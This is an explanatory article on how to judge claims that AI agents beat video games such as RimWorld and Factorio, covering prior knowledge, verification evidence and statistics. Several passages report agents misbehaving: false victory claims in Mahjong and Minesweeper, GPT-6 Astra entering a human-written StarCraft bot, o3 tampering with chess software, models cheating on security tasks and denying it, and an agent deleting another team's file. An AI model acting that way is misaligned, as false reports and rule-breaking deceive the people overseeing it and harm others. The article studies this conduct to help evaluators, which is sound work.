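The guides coincided with the largest improvement, and summaries of past games added no wins at this difficulty. But even if neither the guides nor the fuller prompt made any difference, more than a third of such comparisons would show a gap as large as the one between three wins and six. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the result as suggesting a direction, not as a firm finding.

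Two other models also received the guides and summaries from the Gemini games. Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won a game, and each played only five per condition, so these changes may be noise. Still, a guide that helps one model won't necessarily help another.

Later models do far better on both games. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that within months, leading models went from barely beating the original to winning more than 90% of runs at its easiest setting. The original came out nearly a decade ago and models know a lot about it, so Epoch also tested them on the sequel. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's.

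Astra won more often on the sequel, the less familiar game, but the sequel's hardest setting is also easier. Top human players win about 95% of the time there, compared with 85% on the original. Astra's higher win rate therefore doesn't show that knowledge of the game is useless. As Mantell and Stewart conclude, the models' results on the original probably don't come solely from prior knowledge. The sequel was also about six months old when OpenAI released Astra, so some early guides may have reached Astra's training data. This kind of test works best in the first weeks after a game comes out, on models that are already available.

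### An obscure game can still have public answers

The four sources can mix even in a little-known game such as ChipWits, a puzzle game in which the player programs a robot by laying out chips. In *Codex beats ChipWits*, didierrlopes reports having Codex finish the main game with GPT-5.5. The agent kept notes on the current mission in one file and general lessons in another, and a third file held solutions to earlier missions. didierrlopes credits these files with much of the progress. He also nudged the agent a few times, once reminding it not to touch the walls.

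The agent then tried to beat the best public scores on some harder challenges. On one, it finished in 410 cycles, beating the record of 496, without didierrlopes giving it the winning solution. On another, called Spring Cleaning, it tried for many hours but never got beyond 75% of the task. didierrlopes then gave it the winning solution, and after several more hours the agent found a faster version. Only the first result is evidence that the agent could find a solution, since on Spring Cleaning it improved one it had been given.

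didierrlopes assumes that ChipWits is absent from the models' training data. But the winning solutions are on a public website, and the agent had been comparing its results with public scores. To be confident in the 410-cycle result, a reader would want to see from the log that the agent never opened the solutions.

### Changing the rules of a known game

Experimenters can alter an old game instead of waiting for a new one. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model has to find the single best next move in each. Epoch keeps the game's identity secret so that developers can't prepare their models for it. Each puzzle requires only one move, so the set doesn't test whether an agent can keep adapting over a long run.

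Changing a game's map separates skill from prior knowledge less well than changing its rules. ByteDance Seed (2026) tests agents on games including NetHack and Wesnoth, and notes that procedural generation makes each run different. This prevents an agent from following a memorized route, but players have discussed the tactics of both games online for decades, and the agent may have learned them in training. RimWorld also generates a new planet for each game, but the standard advice for players still applies on most planets.

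ARC-AGI-3 goes further by testing models on short interactive games that are unfamiliar to them. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and 62.7% in the default one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline. These results are strong evidence that Astra, the model that finished RimWorld, can work out new rules, at least in short games and with a suitable harness. They make pure recall a less likely explanation of the RimWorld result, but RimWorld is much longer, and Astra's knowledge of the game could still have saved it many mistakes.

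Adjusting a harness to particular games can also build in knowledge that doesn't transfer. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) describes a study in which models revised harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and improved them on practice games. On games the researchers had held back, the average gain was 2.80 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.44 to a gain of 7.35.

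### Why the RimWorld run wasn't an ordinary first playthrough

焦生肉 describes the RimWorld run as a first playthrough and considers 15 hours a typical pace for a newcomer. The comparison is misleading because a newcomer usually knows very little about the game, while GPT-6 Astra was probably trained on a great deal of text about RimWorld, and Apocriton's instruction allowed it to search the web for anything else.

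The agent wrote a guide for itself, but this doesn't show that it learned from play. A reader with the published files and a dated log could trace where individual entries came from. For example, insects sometimes attack RimWorld colonies built inside mountains. If the agent wrote a warning about them before any had appeared, the warning came from training or a search, but if it wrote the warning after losing a colonist to them, it more likely learned from the loss.

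An easy first check is to ask the same model, before it plays and without tools, to write a guide to escaping by spaceship. Anything that appears in both the guide and the agent's later notes is weak evidence that the agent learned from playing. Three kinds of comparison run would give stronger evidence.

To test an agent without web search, the experimenter should block internet access in the software, since an instruction alone may not stop the agent from searching. If the agent finishes the game about as often as it did with search, it didn't need to search. It may still have relied on what it learned about the game in training, so these runs can't separate skill from knowledge of the game.

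If the experimenter deletes all of an agent's notes halfway through a run, the agent loses its plans for the colony as well as its lessons about the game, so a collapse might show only that the agent needs a memory. A cleaner test would start some new colonies with the finished guide and others without it, while letting all the agents take new notes. The difference in results between the two groups would measure how much the guide helped.

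Changing the rules would test the model's prior knowledge most directly. In RimWorld, rice grows quickly, and corn grows slowly but yields more per harvest. A mod could swap their growing times and yields and show the new values in the interface. The game would be about as hard as before. An agent that relied on memory would plant rice for a quick first harvest and run short of food, while one that checked the values would plant corn. The mod would have to change many such facts, because a single swap affects only one decision.

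Colonies vary a lot, so each version needs several runs. Five runs of each of the four versions (original set-up, no search, no guide and altered rules) would take about 300 hours, at about 15 hours of active time per run.

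## Checking that the win is real and was earned by play

An agent reported to have won may never have reached the ending, or may have reached it by some means other than playing under the stated rules. A picture of the credits can show that the game ended, but not how the agent got there, so a judge usually needs more than one kind of evidence.

### Victories that never happened

Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes a contest in the AI Village, a project that gives several agents a computer each and a shared goal. Seven agents tried to complete as many games as possible, working three hours a day for five days with no game-specific tools, and did not win any.

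Claude Opus 4.1 reported a win at Mahjong Solitaire, in which the player clears tiles by matching them in pairs. It had clicked on tiles but hadn't matched a single pair. It also claimed significant progress in a strategy game when it hadn't got past the start of the tutorial.

Claude Opus 4 similarly claimed that it had flagged all ten mines in Minesweeper and that the counter of unflagged mines read 000. It had flagged only four, and the counter read 006. Binksmith finds it hard to tell whether such claims are honest misreadings, but has the impression that agents imagine success much more often than failure.

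These models are more than a year old and read screens badly, so current ones should make fewer of these mistakes. But even with better vision, an agent's own account isn't evidence, because the model writes it from whatever is in its context window. If the agent misreads the screen and records a win in its notes, compaction may later discard the screenshot and keep the note, and the agent will then treat its own mistake as a fact. In the same contest, OpenAI's o3 spent almost the whole week looking for a spreadsheet that appeared in its memory but probably never existed. If the agent has been told to work autonomously, a false declaration of victory may also end the run, so the agent has no later turn in which to notice the error.

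An agent's report of a failure needs checking too. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games and abandoned most of them as broken, usually because it had misclicked.

Asking the agent whether it played fairly doesn't help much either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping the task and some deception. The catalogue collects only bad cases, so it can't show how common they are.

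### The StarCraft bot that a person had written

StarSkirmish is an ongoing contest in which language models write bots, programs that play the real-time strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. Under the main rules, as described in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026), each model has an hour to develop a bot in C++. The bot plays as the Protoss, one of the game's three factions, on one of three maps. Some bots written by people also compete.

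On October 2, 2026, GPT-6 Astra was losing to the human-written bots. It then downloaded Stardust, a leading Protoss bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen created in 2020, and ran it instead of its own code. Kai McPheeters, who created the contest, restored Astra's earlier code so that Stardust wouldn't contaminate it, and let the model continue.

Press accounts disagreed about what to call this. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, treats it as cheating and theft. Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026) calls the model's behavior very human. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) reports a debate over whether Astra was cheating, solving a problem or pursuing its objective in an unexpected way.

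One argument for calling it cheating is that the contest is meant to compare bots that models develop, and a model that enters somebody else's bot has skipped that task. Stardust's license also counts against Astra. It lets people reuse the code but forbids them to enter forks (versions built from it) in StarCraft AI competitions without written consent from its author, bmnielsen. He added this condition because many barely altered copies of an earlier bot, Locutus, were entered in tournaments in 2018. He also warns that he will be much stricter about Protoss forks, and StarSkirmish allows only Protoss.

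But programmers reuse public code all the time, and Kotzer's summary of the rules includes no ban on it. If nobody told Astra that the bot had to be its own work, it may simply have looked for the best way to win. The Locutus episode suggests that human competitors have reasoned the same way.

The license weakens the defense, because a careful programmer would read it before entering the code in a tournament. We don't know whether Astra read it. But a judge doesn't need to settle what Astra intended, because a win by Stardust would have been evidence of Nielsen's ability to write a bot, not Astra's. Organizers could avoid much of this argument by stating in advance which outside material a model may use.

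A few hours after restoring the code, McPheeters said that Astra could now beat top-tier bots. Restoring the old code removed Stardust from the bot, but Astra may still have had parts of Stardust in its context window or notes. Comparing the new bot's code with Stardust's would show whether Astra had copied anything substantial.

An earlier experiment with chess also involved a losing agent. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which Palisade Research told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 won no games by normal play and interfered with the game's software in 88% of its runs. The older o1-preview attempted this in 36% of 123 runs. The rates would probably be lower in a game the agent can win. Judging by both cases, though, the first place to look in a long run is the period after the agent has repeatedly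 failed at something it needs.

### How often agents cheat on other tasks

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

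| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios covering 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

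These figures are a good reason to check a completion, but they aren't rates for games. A long game gives an agent many more chances to break a rule than a short task does, but a rocket launch or the credits may be harder to fake than a score from a flawed test. The lowest rate, 0.8%, is also for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model than the GPT-6 Astra that played RimWorld, so it isn't the chance that the RimWorld win was improper.

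Cheating in a single-player game does little harm. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a remark that such cheating matters because the same tendency could cause more serious trouble elsewhere.

### Written bans and enforced limits

An experimenter can forbid an action in the prompt or build software that makes the action impossible. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested how well prompt rules work. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the basic prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed honestly.

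Instructions against cheating reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even under the strictest prompt, however, eight models still got some passes by cheating, and in four models the instructions sometimes increased cheating. A written ban is therefore worth having, but it isn't evidence that the agent obeyed. An enforced limit works even when the agent ignores instructions, provided the agent can't get around it.

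### What to ask for, in order of usefulness

Five kinds of evidence can help a judge establish that a particular win happened and that the agent earned it by playing. They are listed from most to least useful.

1. A complete action log. The harness should record it, with times, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. If the log includes the game's responses, it can rule out a false victory. If it also covers files and internet use, it can rule out most ways of winning without playing. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed logs of this kind and found that GPT-5 had solved three tasks in a security benchmark, and o3 one, with answers from the internet. The scores alone wouldn't have revealed this.

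2. An independent rerun. Somebody else runs the same model in the same harness under the same rules. A success rules out an explanation that depends on the original author's computer, such as leftover files or unreported help. It doesn't verify the original run, and it needs its own log because the second agent could break the same rule as the first. A failed rerun doesn't prove that the original win was false, either.

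3. A full recording. Unbroken video from the first action to the ending rules out a false victory and footage joined together from separate runs. It doesn't rule out anything that happens off screen. Someone who watched only the StarCraft matches would have seen a Protoss bot playing well, with no sign of who had written it.

4. Save files. A judge can load the final save and inspect the settings, the colony or factory and its stocks, which makes an invented ending much less likely. A series of dated saves is better because a sudden jump in supplies would stand out. But somebody can edit a save, and the last one contains little about how the agent reached that point.

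5. Checksums of the game files. A checksum is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. Matching checksums from before and after a run make it very unlikely that the game's program or data files differed at the end. They don't rule out the use of a testing menu, which can alter a game without changing those files. They take little effort, however, so there is hardly any reason to leave them out.

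Whoever reads a log can miss the cheating in it. Kouremetis notes that earlier audits of security tests had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs, far below his own figure, though the models and methods differed. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. His solution is to build in opportunities to cheat and have software detect automatically when an agent takes one. A simpler version for games would be a harness that records every time anyone opens a forbidden menu or changes a protected file.

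### The evidence for the RimWorld and Factorio wins

| Evidence | RimWorld | Factorio |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | None mentioned; the agent's own notes are public | None mentioned |
| Independent rerun | None reported | None reported |
| Recording | Public video; the article doesn't specify whether it covers the whole run | Madden recorded the whole run; a timelapse is public |
| Save files | None mentioned | None mentioned |
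| Checksums | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Other | Both instructions; a discussion stream | Picture of the launch; chart of production and research |

Neither account gives any reason to suspect misconduct. Both authors published more than a bare claim. Gaps like these are normal in hobby projects, but they limit what an outsider can confirm.

For RimWorld, the video is the best public evidence that the colony escaped. The evidence about how it escaped is weaker, because the bans on editing game files and using developer mode seem to have existed only as written instructions. Apocriton reminded the agent of both bans in the second instruction that 焦生肉 prints. The agent's notes can show what it planned, but they are its own account.

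The instruction also left unclear whether changing a mod's configuration counts as editing the game. An agent allowed to work with files and told to carry on through technical faults might reasonably make such a change to get past one. A list of the files that changed during the run, with times, would show whether this happened.

The evidence that the Factorio run stayed within the rules is stronger because Madden's library enforced its restrictions. His production statistics provide a further check. If an agent had created the rocket parts directly, as Claude once created items in the FactoMCP project, the totals of materials produced or gathered should fall short of what the rocket required.

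The library's limits hold only if the agent couldn't reach the game another way. Codex can run commands as well as call a game library, so its permissions matter as much as the library's code. Madden could show whether Codex had another way in, without another run, by publishing the code, the permissions and, if he kept it, the log of Codex's commands. For RimWorld, the most useful addition would be a log from the agent software, which could show whether the agent followed the two bans.

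## Working out what one run, or a few, can show

A single completion with a full log and no rule-breaking establishes that the agent can finish the game, but not that it usually does. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* lists games that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten, including Pokémon FireRed and a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2. A reader would also need the number of attempts at each game to work out how often the model wins.

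### From one win to a range of success rates

An agent's success rate is the share of runs it would finish in many attempts under the same conditions. Nobody can observe this rate directly, but a few results can rule out some values. A 95% interval is the usual way to express the remaining values. It leaves out rates so low or so high that the results would have been very surprising.

If an agent wins its only attempt, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower limit is 2.5% because an agent with that success rate would win a single attempt only 2.5% of the time, the conventional cutoff for "very surprising" at each end of the interval. The upper limit is 100% because an agent that always wins would also have produced this result.

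If an agent wins one of five attempts, the lower limit on its win rate is about 0.5%, because an agent with that rate would win at least once in five attempts 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is about 72%, because an agent with that rate would win at most once 2.5% of the time.

| Wins | Attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% to 97.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
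| 1 | 5 | 0.5% to 72% |
| 5 | 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 9 | 10 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 90 | 100 | 82% to 95% |

GPT-6 Astra's RimWorld win and its 141-hour Minecraft failure belong in the top two rows. Those results alone are consistent with Astra rarely finishing RimWorld and usually finishing Minecraft.

These intervals assume that the attempts are independent and that nothing important changes between them. Those assumptions fail if the agent carries its notes from one game to the next, or if a developer repairs the harness after each failure.

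What is being repeated also matters. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, trained small neural networks to play that card game. For one character, they ran the same training method three times from different random starting points. The three networks won 114, 28 and 29 of the same 1,024 games. Those games measured each network's success rate quite precisely, but anyone who had trained only the first network would have badly overestimated the method. Similarly, running twenty RimWorld colonies with one strategy guide written by the model would test that guide thoroughly, but it wouldn't show how good the model's guides usually are.

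### Attempts that nobody sees

Suppose an agent finishes a game 10% of the time and its owner tries 20 times. Each attempt has a 90% chance of failing, so the chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The owner therefore has about an 88% chance of getting at least one win to publish. The table gives this chance for other rates and numbers of attempts.

| True success rate | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
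|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

A video of the win would look much the same in every cell. How much a published win shows about reliability depends on the number of unpublished attempts. If the owner made only one attempt, the win is some evidence against a success rate as low as 10%. But an agent with a 10% success rate would normally win at least once in 20 attempts.

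The 20 attempts needn't come from one person. If 20 hobbyists each try once and only the winner posts, that person can truthfully report winning on the first attempt. Readers who follow AI news mostly see the winners, so they should be cautious about inferring a success rate from a few posts by different people.

A single run can also include several attempts. The RimWorld agent may have abandoned some colonies before the one that escaped. If each colony had a 20% chance of escaping and the agent could try five, it would succeed about 67% of the time.

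Deciding when to stop can have a similar effect. Madden extended a single Factorio run because it was going well. But if an experimenter regularly extends good runs and ends poor ones early, the poor ones stop before they can count as failures.

When a developer picks the best of several versions of an agent, that version may simply have had the luckiest games. Chen and Xie ran into this problem when they gave their networks a little more training. The new version for one character, the Regent, won 148 of 1,024 test games, compared with 118 for the old one. They had compared versions for five characters, so one promising result was not very surprising. On 2,048 new games, the old version won 251 and the new one 252. Another character's network had improved from 26 wins to 41 in 256 development games, then did slightly worse than the old version in the test. A developer who tries several prompts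 for a RimWorld agent and reports the best one's win runs the same risk, and has far fewer games with which to detect it.

### What a long win implies about mistakes

A win in a long game is better evidence about an agent's individual decisions than about its success rate. Suppose a game takes 10,000 decisions, and the agent has the same small chance, *e*, of making a run-ending error at each one. It then wins with probability (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. For an agent that wins half its runs, this probability is 0.5 and *e* is about 0.00007, or only one fatal error in about 14,000 decisions.

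The figure assumes that half of all runs succeed, which a single win can't establish. With the lower limit for one win, 2.5%, the same formula gives one fatal error in about 2,700 decisions. That is still a demanding standard, and about the strongest that one 10,000-decision win can support.

These are also only the errors the agent didn't recover from. If it can repair nine out of ten serious errors, it could make one every 1,400 decisions and still win half the time. Recovering from errors is a valuable skill, but it is different from avoiding them, and it is easier in forgiving settings. In a game without enemies or a deadline, such as Madden's Factorio run, few errors are fatal, so the agent could have made almost any number of them and still launched the rocket.

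Difficulty settings can change the result a lot. On the original Slay the Spire, Mantell and Stewart report that Astra won 98% of runs at the base difficulty and 17% at the hardest. If a full run takes about as many decisions at both settings, the formula gives a fatal-error rate nearly 90 times higher at the hardest. This is presumably because many more of the model's ordinary mistakes were fatal there, not because its judgment got 90 times worse. For the same reason, an error rate calculated from RimWorld's second easiest difficulty wouldn't apply to the harder ones.

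Reloading a saved game weakens the inference further. Suppose a run has ten dangerous fights and the agent has an even chance of winning each one. With one try at each fight, it wins all ten in about one run in a thousand. With up to three tries at each, it wins all ten in 26% of runs without playing any better. A single-save mode such as RimWorld's commitment mode removes these extra tries, so a win there is stronger evidence that the agent either avoided disasters or dealt with the consequences.

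Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026) explain in *AlphaDefect* that "save and load" has two meanings in Slay the Spire. For human players of the original game, it means quitting during a fight and returning to its start, with the same random outcomes as before. Among AI researchers, it means that an agent can access the game's random seed and so knows future outcomes. A statement that an agent played without save and load may rule out only one of these advantages, so a careful report would say whether the agent had each one.

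The formula also assumes that every decision is equally likely to lose the run. For one of Chen and Xie's early networks, the final act's boss accounted for 7% of decisions and 59% of losses, so a decision there was about 19 times as likely to lose the run as one elsewhere. In RimWorld, the ship's 15-day startup may be similarly risky. An agent could make thousands of safe decisions about crops and furniture and still be poor at the few most likely to lose the run.

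A lost run may not contain any errors. Chen, Yu and Komiyama point out that a run of Slay the Spire 2 can be won after poor decisions and lost after good ones. They call the outcome of a single run "weak evidence" of how good its decisions were.

### A claim with a hundred games behind it

Amber Eye, a program that plays the original Slay the Spire, is a good example of a well-sampled claim. 8e9f reports in *Amber Eye* that the program won 90 of 100 games with one character at the highest difficulty, which gives an interval of about 82% to 95% for its win rate. 8e9f uploaded all 100 games, including the losses, and comments on one in which the program managed its resources badly. The games included 19 wins in a row, which would have looked like a perfect record if 8e9f had published only those.

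Amber Eye, which is not a language model, started with almost no knowledge of the game and learned by playing about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer. Those games were training, so only the 100 test games count toward the interval. The result is strong evidence that this program wins this game reliably.

Specialized programs are also much faster to test. An Amber Eye game takes 30 to 60 minutes, so 100 games take at most about 100 hours. 100 RimWorld runs at 15 hours each would take 1,500 hours.

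With hundreds of games, researchers can even check a prediction. Chen, Yu and Komiyama measured how often their networks won Slay the Spire 2 on test games, then had them play 866 runs on a public livestream. Based on the test results, the expected number of wins was 642.5, and the networks won 645. A livestream also makes it harder to leave out failures, because viewers can count them.

### Separating the model, the harness and the knowledge

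More runs of the same set-up would show how reliably it wins, but not why. An experimenter who wants to know how much of the RimWorld result came from the model, the harness or knowledge of the game has to change one of them at a time. Four conditions would be enough to start:

- Astra with the original harness and web search, as in the reported run
- a different model with everything else unchanged
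- Astra in a plainer harness
- Astra in the original harness, but with no web search and with altered game rules

Even a small change to the harness is worth testing as a separate condition. OpenAI tripled its ARC-AGI-3 scores by changing two settings, according to the title of its article on the benchmark.

Each condition should use the same list of seeds, so that none gets easier planets than the others. The experimenter should also fix the landing site, starting colonists, difficulty and mods, so the agent can't reroll. Matching the setup removes only some of the luck in RimWorld, because events diverge once two agents act differently.

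Chen and Xie's comparison of their network with another program, Spire Mentor, shows how to analyze matched runs. Both played the Regent on the same 400 seeds. Of the 69 seeds that only one program won, the network won 53 and Spire Mentor won 16, so the network was clearly ahead. The other 331 seeds don't help decide which program is better, because both programs won or both lost them.

Changing one thing at a time can still mislead when the parts of a system depend on one another. Spire Mentor searches thousands of possible continuations before each move in a fight, while Chen and Xie's network chooses every action immediately. To find out where each program's strength lay, Chen and Xie combined one program's play in fights with the other's decisions between fights, such as which cards to add to the deck. For the Regent, the four combinations won the following numbers of games out of 400:

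| Decisions between fights | Spire Mentor fights | Chen and Xie's network fights |
|---|---|---|
| Spire Mentor | 18 | 2 |
| Chen and Xie's network | 70 | 55 |

The network wins 55 games with decks it built itself, but only 2 when it plays the fights with decks built by Spire Mentor, which wins 18 on its own. Someone who saw only the drop from 18 to 2 might wrongly conclude that the network can't fight. A model and its harness may suit each other in a similar way, especially if people developed the harness around that model. If the budget allows, the experimenter should therefore add a fifth condition, the different model in the plainer harness.

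Before the first run, the experimenter should write down how many runs each condition will get, what counts as a completion and how many hours a run may take before it counts as a failure. Afterwards, the experimenter should publish every run, including crashes. Chen and Xie did most of this when they tested language models. They drew the seeds before any game started and released every decision, and replaying those decisions reproduces the outcome of all 23 finished games. Astra also played eight games from screenshots and lost them all. Chen and Xie left those games out of their statistics because they hadn't recorded the seeds, so nobody can reconstruct the games.

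### What the runs would cost

Suppose Astra escapes in 80% of runs with its original harness and 40% with a plainer one. An experimenter could easily miss this large difference with only a few runs. They would need about 23 runs per harness for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual statistical threshold. At 15 hours each, the 46 runs would take 690 hours, or nearly 29 days of continuous play.

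All four conditions would take 92 runs and 1,380 hours. Running eight games at once would cut the wait to about a week, but the model would cost the same. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. Telling 60% from 80% takes about 82 runs per condition, or 2,460 hours for two conditions.

Five runs in each of two conditions would take only 150 hours. But if the true completion rates were 40% and 80%, an experiment that small would find a statistically clear difference only about one time in seven. It is still worth publishing, since others can add to it, but failing to find a clear difference wouldn't show that the harness had no effect.

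Agreeing on a rule for stopping early can save money. Chen and Xie planned up to 25 games of Slay the Spire 2 with Astra at the hardest difficulty. To limit the cost, they adopted a rule, before any game had ended, for deciding between a success rate of 34.7% and one of 10%. They would stop and accept the lower rate after no wins in 10 games, one in 15 or two in 19, and the higher rate after three wins with at most two losses or four wins with at most six. An agent with the lower rate would lose ten straight games about 35% of the time, compared with 1.4% for an agent with the higher rate.

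The games were judged in the order they started, which matters when several run at once. Losing runs end sooner than winning ones, so the first ten games to finish would include too many losses. Astra lost the first ten games it started and 11 in total. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate was 24%.

This result seems to conflict with the 35% success rate that Epoch AI reported for Astra on the same game at its hardest difficulty. If the true rate were 35%, Astra would lose 11 games in a row less than 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the set-ups differed. In Epoch's test, Astra played from screenshots and could consult the game's wiki. In Chen and Xie's, it received the game state as text, had no wiki, and could carry forward only a short strategic note and its four latest notes on its actions. Any of these differences might explain the gap, and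 the experiment can't show which. It does show that 11 well-documented runs can be enough to rule out a specific claim about a specific set-up, though they are too few to measure Astra's success rate precisely.

### Scoring milestones instead of completions

A cheaper option is to score how far each run gets, as Epoch AI does with objectives in Earthborne Rangers. Hopkins and colleagues use production in Factorio, which can range from about 30 resources a minute early in the game to millions a second in advanced factories. Both measures can separate agents that never reach an ending, because they show when one failed run got much further than another.

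For RimWorld, the milestones could be surviving the first winter, finishing the ship research and starting the ship's engines. If agents typically reached one of these after five hours, the experimenter could stop each run there, and 46 runs would take 230 hours instead of 690.

An agent that gets further on average doesn't always win more games, though. In Chen and Xie's 11 games, Astra reached floor 34.5 on average and won none, while their own network reached floor 32.8 on the same seeds and won one. One win is too few to prove that the network was better, but ranking the two by average floor alone would have put Astra ahead.

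Some strategies help early in a run but hurt later. Chen, Yu and Komiyama note that in Slay the Spire 2, adding cards often helps a player survive at first but harms the run overall, because the last bosses require a different kind of deck. A RimWorld colony that gets rich quickly would reach many milestones early but then face larger raids.

Experimenters should choose the milestones before the runs, because otherwise they may pick the ones that favor their preferred agent. They should also let some runs in each condition continue to the end, to check that the agents that reach a milestone more often also finish more often.

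## Comparing the result with human players

An agent that wins most of its runs could be slower than a casual player or better than any champion. Comparing it with people requires a human baseline, and a completion report should include the choices that affect whether that baseline is fair.

### People, outcomes and conditions

People who play these games range from beginners still learning the controls, to regulars who know the game but rarely play for speed, to experts who may have practiced a single goal for hundreds of hours. An agent can easily beat the beginners and still lose badly to the experts, so "human-level" means little unless the report names the group. The report should also give the group's size, which can be as small as one person, as it was for the expert baseline in Earthborne Rangers.

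The ranking of players can depend on which outcome is compared. Suppose one RimWorld player spends 60 hours on each colony and escapes from nine out of ten, while another spends 20 hours on each and escapes from three out of ten. The first ranks higher by win rate and the second by speed, but they tie at about 67 hours of play per escape when failed colonies are included. Comparing the quality of the colony or factory would require another measure, such as how much the factory produces in an hour without player input.

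Both sides should also play the same map at the same difficulty level, with the same mods and rules for saving. If the agent may search the web, the human players should be allowed to read the wiki. Both should have had the same amount of practice, because a person's tenth attempt isn't a fair comparison for an agent's first. An experimenter can't remove what a model learned in training, but could partly compensate by letting the human players study guides before they start.

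### Whether 15 hours is typical of a newcomer

焦生肉 says that 15 hours is typical of a newcomer but gives no times for human players, and four features of the run make the claim hard to test.

First, the 15 hours are active time, so the closest human equivalent is time at the keyboard, including time spent thinking while the game is paused. RimWorld players pause often because they can still give orders while the game is paused, and the game's own clock doesn't count that time.

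Game speed matters even more. At normal speed, a day in RimWorld lasts 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, and a year has 60 days. The ordinary controls can also run the game at three or six times normal speed, and Apocriton's mods extended these options by an unstated amount. The last row of the table assumes a mod that runs the game at 15 times normal speed.

| Speed | Colony time in 15 hours without pauses | Real time for the ship's 15-day startup |
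|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54 days | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Triple | 162 days | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Sixfold | 324 days | 42 minutes |
| Fifteenfold | 810 days | 17 minutes |

The same 15 hours could therefore cover less than one in-game year or more than 13. Newcomers tend to play slowly because they have to read descriptions and watch what their colonists do. If the agent ran the game at high speed, it may have needed far more in-game time than a newcomer who also took 15 hours. The in-game date of the escape would show how much time the agent used.

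The low difficulty is fair if the human players also use it, as many newcomers would. It probably helps the colony survive more than it shortens the game, since the colony still has to reach a ship and wait out the startup. Commitment mode puts the agent at a disadvantage, because a newcomer who can reload after a disaster is more likely to finish.

New players also search the web, but a model can read a long wiki page in seconds. Because the model already knows about the game, the closest human comparison would be someone who had read guides for years but never played.

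A "typical" completion time can also leave out most of the people who tried. Suppose 20 newcomers each get up to 60 hours, and eight finish the game after about 30. A site that collects completion times would report about 30 hours, although 12 of the 20 didn't finish.

Fifteen hours is probably quick for a newcomer, who has to learn the game while trying to win it, but it may be ordinary for a regular player on the second easiest difficulty with the same speed mods. Having ten regular players start from the agent's starting position, and counting every loss, would give a much better comparison than the press remark.

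### The Factorio launch beside human times

Human times for Factorio are easier to find, partly because the game awards achievements (badges) for winning within 15 hours and within eight hours. An achievement shows only that a player finished within the limit, and players who earn one have usually aimed for it, so neither limit is an average human time.

| Human comparison | Who is in it | Time to win |
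|---|---|---|
| Completion-time surveys | Players who finished and chose to submit a time, with beginners and veterans mixed together | Typically several tens of hours |
| "No time for chitchat" achievement | Mostly players who know the game and plan for the limit | Within 15 hours |
| "There is no spoon" achievement | Practiced players, often with factory layouts prepared in advance | Within 8 hours |
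| Speedruns | A few specialists who rehearse a route many times | Under 3 hours for the best |

GPT-5.6 Sol finished in 13.5 hours of game time, faster than most people who submit a time to a survey. It met the first limit of 15 hours but not the second of 8 hours. The best speedrunners launch a rocket in a quarter of that 13.5 hours or less.

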